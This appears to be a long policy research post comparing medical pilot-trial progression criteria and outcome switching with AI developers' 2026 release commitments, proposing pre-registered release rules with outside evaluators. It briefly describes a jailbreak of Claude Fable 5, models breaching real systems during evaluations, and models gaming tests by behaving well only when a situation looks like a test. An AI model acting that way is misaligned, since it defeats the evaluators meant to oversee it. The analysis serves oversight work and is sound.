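Seventeen pilots clearly missed at least one of their criteria, and in 12 of them the researchers still thought a main trial was feasible. In most cases they planned to change something first, such as the number of hospitals or the way they recruited patients. Those decisions may well have been right. But 34 of the 37 pilots had used targets without an amber band, so many of these teams in effect added a middle outcome after missing a criterion.

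Only three of the 30 teams that wanted to go ahead with a trial named a funder, so a lack of money may have later stopped some of them from running it.

Outsiders could seldom check whether the criteria were the original ones. Mellor and colleagues compared each finished pilot with its earlier protocol or registration. The criteria matched in 10 cases and differed in four. For 22 pilots the earlier record contained no criteria, and one pilot had no earlier record. Only one team explained a change. Mellor and colleagues suspect that some teams added criteria after peer reviewers asked for them, which would let a team choose targets it had already met.

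The review left out 251 publications because they had no explicit criteria, so the pilots it covered were the better-documented ones. *The reporting of progression criteria in protocols of pilot trials* covers an earlier period, 2013 to 2017, when only 45 of 227 protocols (20%) included any. Criteria seem to be more common in funding applications. *Inclusion of progression criteria in external randomised pilot trials* reports them in 51% of outline applications and 73% of full applications to a British public program, although the program had already screened out many weaker proposals by the second stage.

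Drug companies may do better than this. About two thirds of the staff whom Thömmes and colleagues surveyed said that teams always or almost always followed the quantitative rules they had set, but these people were reporting on their own employers.

### Switched outcomes and public registers

A team can keep its cut-off but make a go decision more likely by changing what it measures. Suppose a useless drug has a 15% chance of a go decision on one measure, as in Shan's example. If the researchers can choose the best of three independent measures after seeing the results, the chance rises to 39% (1 − 0.85³).

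In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked how often researchers switch outcomes. They took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and compared the reported outcomes with those in the protocol or public register from before the trial. In 58 trials, they found at least one discrepancy that the researchers had not declared. Researchers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying so.

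Many of these discrepancies concerned minor outcomes, and not all were attempts to make a failed trial look successful. However, thirteen trials left out a planned primary outcome altogether. Goldacre and colleagues also cite an earlier review in which switching favored statistically significant results in about half the trials where this could be assessed.

They counted an openly declared change as correct reporting, since there are often good reasons to change a plan. They added two measures at the end of their own study and told readers they had done so. The distinction between declared and undeclared changes matters for release rules because readers can discount a result only if they know about the change.

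All five journals had endorsed the reporting standard that the trials breached, but they enforced it weakly. Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected every letter they received.

Public registration seems to have reduced the share of clinical trials that find a benefit. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all supported by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, after registration became mandatory, two (8%) did.

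A fall that steep suggests that some of the older successes depended on choosing the outcome after seeing the data. It can't all be due to registration, though, because standard care for heart disease improved over those decades, which makes a further benefit harder to find. The trials in the *COMPare* audit date from well into the era of registers, so registration didn't stop researchers from switching outcomes, but it did allow others to catch them.

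### What AI developers did with their commitments

AI developers have made far fewer decisions, and nobody has audited them in this way. The best-documented events of 2026 are changes to the rules themselves.

In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. It argued mainly that a careful developer that stops alone may only let less careful ones take the lead, so much of the new policy sets out what the whole industry should do. An obvious objection is that Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. thezvi described the new policy as built around flexibility, and a policy like that can't easily bind the company too.

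Anthropic made the change publicly, in a new numbered version. By that month it had also trained a Mythos-class model, which it did not release to the public until June. No public evidence connects the two events, and the hold counts in Anthropic's favor, since the company held a model for four months while giving up its promise to hold models back. But without such a rule, a developer can also release a model without violating its own policy.

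OpenAI told reporters on August 18 that it was rewriting its framework. It had said 11 days earlier that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it would not reach a verdict for another two weeks. According to Axios, OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were now approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI presented its new measures as a tightening, with more monitoring throughout development, earlier safeguards, and more computing power for studying how its systems reason and act. It said they were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach.

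A skeptic would object that a company should not rewrite its thresholds when a model is right at one of them. Trial teams set criteria before a pilot to prevent this kind of change. But a company is likely to discover what is wrong with a threshold's wording when a model first comes near it, and OpenAI appears to have judged Astra under the old version anyway.

Whether such a change loosens or tightens the rule matters more than the fact that the rule changed. In the 500-task example, a developer that raises the release limit from one failure to four after seeing its score increases an unacceptable model's chance of release from 4% to 44%. If it lowers the limit to zero, the chance falls below 1%. An outsider would therefore want to see the old and new rules side by side, with the scores the developer had when it made the change.

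OpenAI's framework also authorises a revision in advance, letting the company reduce its safeguards and still comply if a rival releases a comparable model without them. This is reasonable up to a point, since caution then prevents less harm. But OpenAI itself would judge whether the reduction added meaningfully to the risk, and its promise to stay more protective than the rival requires little if the rival has almost no protection.

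### Broken, revised or too vague to break

The undeclared outcomes in the *COMPare* audit are broken rules, because the trial researchers had written down what they would measure and then reported something else without saying so. The By-Band-Sleeve team revised a rule openly when it lowered its recruitment targets and went on to the main trial. Anthropic also revised a rule openly in February. An open revision can be just as convenient as a breach, but outsiders can see it and object.

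The hardest cases are those where nobody could show that a rule was broken. The wording of OpenAI's framework doesn't settle whether the company should have halted all development of Astra on August 7, rather than just the work that fell short of its new security rules. Anyone who counts "cannot rule out" as Critical could argue that it should have. OpenAI could answer that Astra was not Critical until the company said so on September 1, by which time the safeguards were ready.

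The decision not to release GPT-6.1 raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI said the model had missed its bar, and the company probably did follow some internal rule. But it never published the bar, as Fazl Barez complained, so outsiders can't tell whether it followed a rule set in advance or made a judgment at the time. Such vagueness also stops a developer from getting credit for keeping its word.

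Some of the most serious events, such as the Hugging Face breach, fell outside the release rules, so even perfect compliance would not have prevented them. Axios reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations, which compliance with a release rule would not have prevented either.

None of these AI cases is a clear breach, but that is weak evidence that organisations keep to their rules. Only a clear rule can be clearly breached, and the commitments clear enough to break are the ones most likely to be revised. Anthropic, for example, has dropped its earlier, fairly definite promise to pause.

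### What this suggests about η₀

In the medical evidence, people who resolve unclear results about their own projects tend to go ahead, in universities as well as in companies. A developer that earns money from a release probably does the same, though this is a guess based on medicine. That tendency would put η₀ above 0.5 and η₁ below it. In the 500-task example, an η₀ of 0.8 would let through 36% of unacceptable models, compared with 24% for a coin toss.

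There are reasons to expect something lower. AstraZeneca seems to have improved its judgment, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1. The drug firms that found it hardest to stop had only one or two products, while OpenAI had another version ready within 50 days. If Guedj and Scharfstein's explanation also applies to AI developers, they will drop an intermediate version fairly readily but struggle to drop a flagship they have promised to customers and investors. GPT-6.1 was an intermediate version, so its withdrawal doesn't show whether a developer would drop a flagship.

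A number is out of reach for now, because η₀ depends on something the public record doesn't contain, namely which models should have been stopped. If q is the share of gray results that come from unacceptable models, then

share that end in release = qη₀ + (1 − q)(1 − η₁).

Outsiders can see whether a model was released or withdrawn, but not whether it was acceptable. Three holds on public release ended in 2026, two with a release and one with a withdrawal. Suppose exactly one of the three models was unacceptable. If it was the one withdrawn, the developers made no mistakes. If it was one of the two released, they released the only unacceptable model and withdrew an acceptable one. The observed share of η₀ errors (unacceptable models that were released) is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second, although the public record is the same in both.

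The pilot trials have the same problem. Twelve of the 17 teams that missed their criteria wanted to go on. If those 12 trials were feasible and the other five were not, no team decided wrongly. If none of the 17 was feasible, 71% of the teams were wrong to want to go on, or 80% excluding the two teams that planned more pilot work.

More cases would help only if someone also established the right decision in each. A released model may reveal its faults in use, as an ineffective drug usually does in phase III, but there is almost no way to check whether a withdrawn model was acceptable. Even if the right decisions were known, there would be too few cases. Estimating an η₀ of about 0.5 to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 96 gray results from unacceptable models. If such models produce a third of all gray results, as they do in the 500-task example when one model in ten is unacceptable,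 that means nearly 300 gray results in total, whereas the public record for 2026 contains eight holds of any kind.

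## What could make a pre-registered middle outcome bind a developer?

Nobody can yet measure η₀ for AI releases, but some ways of resolving a gray result leave less room for error than others. A developer could register its rule before testing, default to no release if a hold is not resolved, require new evidence after every fix, or give the decision to someone else. Each of these measures already exists in part. The proposal to combine them into a release rule is inferred from trial practice, and no developer is known to have tried it.

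### Registering the rule before the test

A registration adds no information about the model. It lowers η₀ by closing off some routes to a wanted answer, such as moving a cut-off, switching the measure, or deciding after a bad score that the test didn't count. To do that, the developer would have to publish the following before the first scored task:

- the model version, the measure and who grades it
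- the number of tasks and both cut-offs
- the action after each of the three results, including limits on internal use
- the exit rule
- the number of earlier versions it has tested under the same rule.

Most of the pre-registration is harmless to publish. An attacker gains nothing from knowing that a model may fail one task in 500. But the test tasks and descriptions of working jailbreaks belong in a sealed part, because a developer could train on the tasks, deliberately or by accident, and the jailbreaks would help attackers.

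A developer can seal a file before a test by publishing its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can practically work back from the hash to the file. After the test, the developer releases the file to people it trusts or to everyone, and they can recompute the hash to check that the file is unchanged. If the file contained only a whole-number cut-off from 0 to 100, an outsider could hash all 101 possibilities and find the match, so the developer should add a long random number to the file before hashing it.

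A dishonest developer could publish hashes of three different rules and later reveal only the rule that suits the result. A numbered public list of hashes, with a duty to reveal the rule behind each one, would prevent that. A hash also can't show whether the sealed rule is any good, so someone outside the company should read the rule beforehand.

There is some precedent for an outside reader with confidential access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February risk report. METR (2026) also read the full text of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the redactions against four criteria. In a 2025 pilot, METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions that the review relied on, but could not publish the answers. In these cases METR read arguments that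 Anthropic had already made. To read a cut-off before a test, a reviewer would need similar access earlier.

A developer can game any registered target. In the 500-task example, a model that refuses every task would pass with a perfect score because it never takes an unauthorized action, so the registration also needs to set a minimum for useful work. Sealing the tasks stops the developer from training on the exact test but not on similar tasks. Some of that training can improve the model, for example by teaching it to ask before opening files, but it is a problem if the model learns to ask only in situations that look like the test.

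### When the evidence doesn't come

A drug stays off the market until a regulator approves it, so an undecided application has the same effect as a refusal. A held model could have the same default. If the deadline passed without the evidence the exit rule requires, the hold would become a no-go, and the developer would have to file a new registration to try again.

Suppose half of the gray results in the 500-task example are still unclear at the deadline. Releasing by default would let through 20% of all unacceptable models by that route alone, while withholding by default would block 4.5% of acceptable ones. If one model in ten is unacceptable, the first default leads to 20 bad releases per thousand models and the second to about 41 needless refusals. Withholding is then the better default if a bad release does more than about twice the harm of a needless refusal. That condition seems easy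 to meet for a model that could help someone attack a hospital, but it may not be for a slightly clumsy coding assistant.

OpenAI's rule for safeguards already has this default but has no deadline. A working exit rule needs both a deadline and a standard to meet, and Anthropic's delay in pretraining has only a date.

Reviewers under deadline pressure may accept weak evidence in the last week. The registration could allow one extension of a fixed length, which would reduce this pressure without making the hold endless. A developer could also give several hundred selected customers access to a "held" model for a year, so the registration should limit who has access and for how long.

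### A new test after every fix

After any change to the model or its safeguards, the developer would run a new test on fresh tasks, and the registration would limit the number of tries. This lowers η₀ because a reviewer can measure whether a fix worked instead of guessing.

Anthropic's repair of Claude Fable 5 in June shows the value and limits of such a test. After Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new misuse classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Federal testers also tried the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. Most fixes get less checking than this. But the 99% figure covers only one known technique, and an attacker would look for another.

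The limit on tries needs to cover only registered tests, because a candidate's luck in private rehearsal doesn't carry over to fresh tasks. If a developer privately tests ten candidates that all fail 1% of the time and submits the one with the best score, that candidate still has only a 4.0% chance of immediate release.

Defining what counts as a change is harder. Developers may adjust prompts and classifiers every week, and they would soon stop following a rule that required hundreds of new tasks for each edit. A registration could require the full test for new weights, new tools or weaker safeguards, and a short check for everything else. The developer would then have a reason to describe large changes as small ones, so an outsider should decide which test each change needs.

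### Giving someone else the decision

In many large drug trials, the sponsor sets up a data monitoring committee. Its members are usually a few clinicians and at least one statistician with no financial stake in the drug. Before the first look at the data, they and the sponsor agree on a charter that sets out when the committee meets, what it sees and which results should make it consider stopping. During the trial, the committee sees outcomes by treatment group, while the sponsor and the investigators normally don't. The committee tells them only whether it recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial.

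The charter often includes statistical boundaries so that repeated looks at the data don't raise the chance of a false positive. With two looks and a 5% overall limit on that chance, a common method (O'Brien–Fleming) requires a p-value below about 0.005 at the halfway point and about 0.048 at the end. The sponsor can overrule the committee, but it would have to explain itself to regulators and ethics committees.

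Committees treat the boundaries as guidelines and can recommend stopping over a harm that nobody thought to put in the charter. Critics of fixed release rules worry that they miss unforeseen dangers. A developer could address most of that worry by letting its managers be stricter than the registered rule, as committees can, but never looser. This would cause some extra false stops.

Copying the practice of hiding interim results may be even more useful. An outside evaluator could hold the tasks, run the test and tell the developer only whether the result was go, gray or no-go. A developer that doesn't know it missed by a single failure has less to argue about. The developer would eventually need to see the failed tasks to fix the model, and the evaluator would then have to retire those tasks.

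A second decider can considerably reduce the share of unacceptable models released, even if it isn't especially accurate. In the 500-task example, a company with an η₀ of 0.8 and an η₁ of 0.2 releases 36% of unacceptable models. Suppose an outside evaluator, wrong 30% of the time in each direction, must also agree to any release after a gray result. If the two err independently, they both wrongly say go for 24% of the unacceptable models with gray results (0.8 × 0.3), and the company releases 13.6% of all unacceptable models. The share of acceptable models it fails to release rises from 1.8% to 4.0%.

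Those figures depend on what the evaluator can see. If the company controls the evidence, and this leads the evaluator to wrongly say go 70% of the time, the company releases 26% of unacceptable models.

Anthropic has given outsiders more access than any other developer has. Johnson reports that it has embedded METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity organization) and the consulting firm Accenture with "employee-like access" to its models. Amodei calls this a voluntary and unilateral commitment, and says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes a voluntary self-regulation framework that technology executives signed with President Trump in September.

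Evaluators with employee-like access should make fewer errors. But employees usually can't veto a launch, and Anthropic can presumably end an arrangement it entered voluntarily.

METR's earlier work for Anthropic shows why a reviewer's vote would need a rule for interpreting it. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR accepted the conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate. Whether that counts as a go depends on whether the reviewer is voting on the conclusion or the evidence, so a registration would have to specify which. The review also appeared in May, about three months after Anthropic's report, which is too late for most release decisions.

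Outside evaluators have weaknesses of their own. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. METR has since grown, and in August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, which should make it less dependent on any one developer. An evaluator that holds sealed tasks and unreleased results also becomes a target for theft. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

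Government testers have more standing but, so far, no general power to approve releases. The UK AI Security Institute relies on developers to give it access voluntarily. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) became CAISSI in the autumn. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations that focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That focus may not cover a test for unauthorized actions in ordinary office work, like the 500-task example, or the bar that GPT-6.1 Astra missed.

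The center does have testing experience. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced pre-release testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Johnson reports that Amodei would like Congress to let the center decide when a pause is warranted. That power would make the center much more like a drug regulator than a monitoring committee.

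### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside evaluators learn a lot from the developer's staff, who know which tests went badly and which logs to ask for, so a dispute at OpenAI in October bears on release rules. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

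The three researchers disagreed in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak reported being told that the reason for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and replied that talking to METR was the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety above OpenAI's near-term interests. The three researchers feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

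Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without seeing the messages and the policies. A company has good reasons to protect model secrets, even from a friendly evaluator. But whichever account is right, METR will learn less if OpenAI's staff now hesitate before answering its questions.

A registration could reduce uncertainty about what staff may tell the evaluator by listing permitted disclosures and naming someone outside the release team to settle doubtful cases within a day or two. Existing law helps only partly. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or within the company, but it does not list private evaluators among those to whom staff can make protected reports.

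### What the law requires

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) counts three US states with laws on developers' safety frameworks: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). According to the legal publication Lawfare, SB 53 and the RAISE Act tie their provisions to annual revenue of $500 million or more.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it reviews its assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. By the time of release, the developer must also publish a summary of those assessments and of any role outside evaluators played in them. The developer still chooses the thresholds, the tests and the acceptable level of risk, and the law does not require it to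 hold back a model after an unclear result.

If a company materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. A developer could therefore loosen a cut-off, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later. A registration that required notice before the change took effect would close this gap.

New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act follows California's disclosure approach instead. Amodei describes all three state laws as transparency legislation. According to Anthropic's summary, its federal proposal would add regular risk reports and independent evaluators to what California and New York already require.

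The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a release rule. Signing is voluntary and is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to define in advance what level of systemic risk they will accept, using measurable tiers and a safety margin. They may go ahead with development, release or use only if they find the risk acceptable. Otherwise they must act, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model, or by adding safeguards and reassessing the risk, which is a defined middle action. But each company proposes its own tiers and judges whether it has met them, and the code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means in practice.

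CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares these approaches and finds that states and countries still disagree on key definitions and scope. They might agree more easily on a shared registration form than on shared cut-offs. The law would specify which fields a developer must fill in, and the developer would supply the numbers.

A developer could already make its registration part of its SB 53 framework, so that breaking it would violate state law. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that the law fully covers. Punishing a company for breaking its own rule, without requiring the rule to be precise, also gives companies a reason to keep their rules vague. Liability can have the same effect. Amodei argues, in a passage quoted with approval in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that AI companies should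 answer for harm when they fail to exercise reasonable care. A registered cut-off that a company ignored would be useful evidence for someone suing it, so its lawyers may prefer not to have one. Compulsory registration would remove that advantage of staying vague.

### The stop that came from outside

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could stop a release within hours. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to selected partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private groups had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch by trying to break them, for thousands of hours in total. No tester had found a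 universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon told officials about its researchers' jailbreak on the evening of June 11. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the next day, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A formal order at about 5:20 p.m. barred access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone.

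Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes an "is informed" letter as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The Commerce Department can use such a letter to tell a company privately that it needs an export license. The department had often used these letters for semiconductors, but never this broadly. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that White House officials made the decision and President Trump then approved it.

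It is unclear what rule the government followed. The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reports that GPT-5.5 and several other models could find the same flaws, but the government left those models alone, so it does not seem to have treated every jailbreak as grounds for a shutdown. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, thought the response was out of proportion.

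An administration official gave Axios a second possibility, that anything at or above "Mythos level" has to go through the government first. That would explain why officials singled out Anthropic. It is a kind of capability threshold, but no public document defined the level beforehand. A source close to Anthropic also told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection.

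How Anthropic responded also seems to have mattered. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access. If so, the decision depended partly on a few phone calls. The Mythos bar best explains which models officials stopped, and the phone calls best explain when, but nobody could have looked up either in advance.

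The hold had no public rule for ending it. Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, argued that the government was demanding the impossible, because a model that can repair insecure code can also reveal where the code is weak. Anthropic got the controls lifted with a narrower fix (the new classifier) and a set of promises. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the June 30 letter lifting them cited Anthropic's commitments to report security risks and to work with the government on release protocols. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed. Fable returned on July 1, after 19 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce.

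If Anthropic's tests are right, this was a false stop, since attackers could get the same help elsewhere. But the government may have had evidence that it never published. Either way, the developer couldn't overrule the decision, as it could under most release rules, but the decision didn't follow criteria registered in advance. ARI wrote in August that the administration was by then regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria.

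Amodei, who was himself affected, still wants the government to be able to block models, but only for four named risks and with protection against political favoritism. Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for jailbreak severity. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would apparently have scored close to zero on the first criterion. The proposal still needs cut-offs before a government could use it to decide when to act.

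### Rivals and antitrust

A developer that is alone in keeping to a strict rule may lose customers to a rival with a looser one and still not prevent the harm. This objection is serious, but a developer can hold a release without falling behind technically. Anthropic spent much of 2026 holding back one model or another, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports an outside group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. The main cost of a release hold is lost revenue, which a company with several products can bear better than one with a single flagship.

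If all the leading developers delayed their releases together, none would lose customers to the others. But US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, and good motives are not a reliable defense. In 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected the society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because such bidding would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. An agreement between AI companies to delay their models until a common date could face the same problem.

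Courts generally treat shared technical standards more leniently. Developers therefore probably face less legal risk if they agree on how to measure a danger, as with the jailbreak scale, and then each register their own cut-offs and release dates. A law requiring every developer to hold a model after a gray result would avoid the problem more cleanly, because the companies would be obeying a statute rather than an agreement with each other. A voluntary accord, even one signed at the White House, doesn't obviously give them the same protection.

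### A model registration for the 500-task example

The numbers below are illustrative. The error rates assume that tasks are independent and that the evaluator catches every failure. They come from the exact binomial formula, so they can differ slightly from the earlier Poisson figures.

| Item | Registered rule |
|---|---|
| Model | Agent A, version 1, with weights, tools and safeguards frozen on the filing date. No earlier versions tested. |
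| Measure | Number of tasks, out of 500 fresh ones, in which the agent takes at least one unauthorized action. |
| Tester | An outside evaluator writes, holds and grades the tasks. The developer learns only the verdict until the evaluator retires them. |
| Validity | Before counting failures, the evaluator checks that the agent completed at least 450 tasks and showed no sign of recognizing more than 25 as tests. An invalid test never leads to release. A second one ends the registration. |
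| Cut-offs | Go at 0–1 failures, gray zone at 2–4, no-go at 5 or more. |
| After a gray result | Hold. The evaluator runs 500 more tasks on the unchanged agent. Go at four or fewer failures in all 1,000, otherwise no-go. |
| After a change | New weights, new tools or weaker safeguards make a new version, and so does any fix. It needs 800 fresh tasks and at most one failure. The developer may try two changed versions. |
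| Use during a hold | Isolated testing only, with no access to outside systems and no customers. |
| Exit rule | The hold ends with a valid verdict or after 60 days. Without a verdict by then, the result is no release. |
| Decider | The evaluator's verdict binds the developer, which may still refuse to release after a go. |
| Rivals | Another company's release changes nothing here. The developer may file a new registration, listing this one. |
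| Staff contact | Staff may answer any question from the evaluator about the tested versions. A named board member settles disputes within two days. |
| Error rates | An agent that fails 1% of tasks has a 5.7% chance of release as version 1, and at most about 6.3% over all three versions. One that fails 0.1% has a 0.3% chance of refusal as version 1 and a 19% chance as a changed version. |
| Publication | This page and a hash of the sealed tasks before testing. All verdicts, failure counts and versions within 30 days of the end, whatever the result. |
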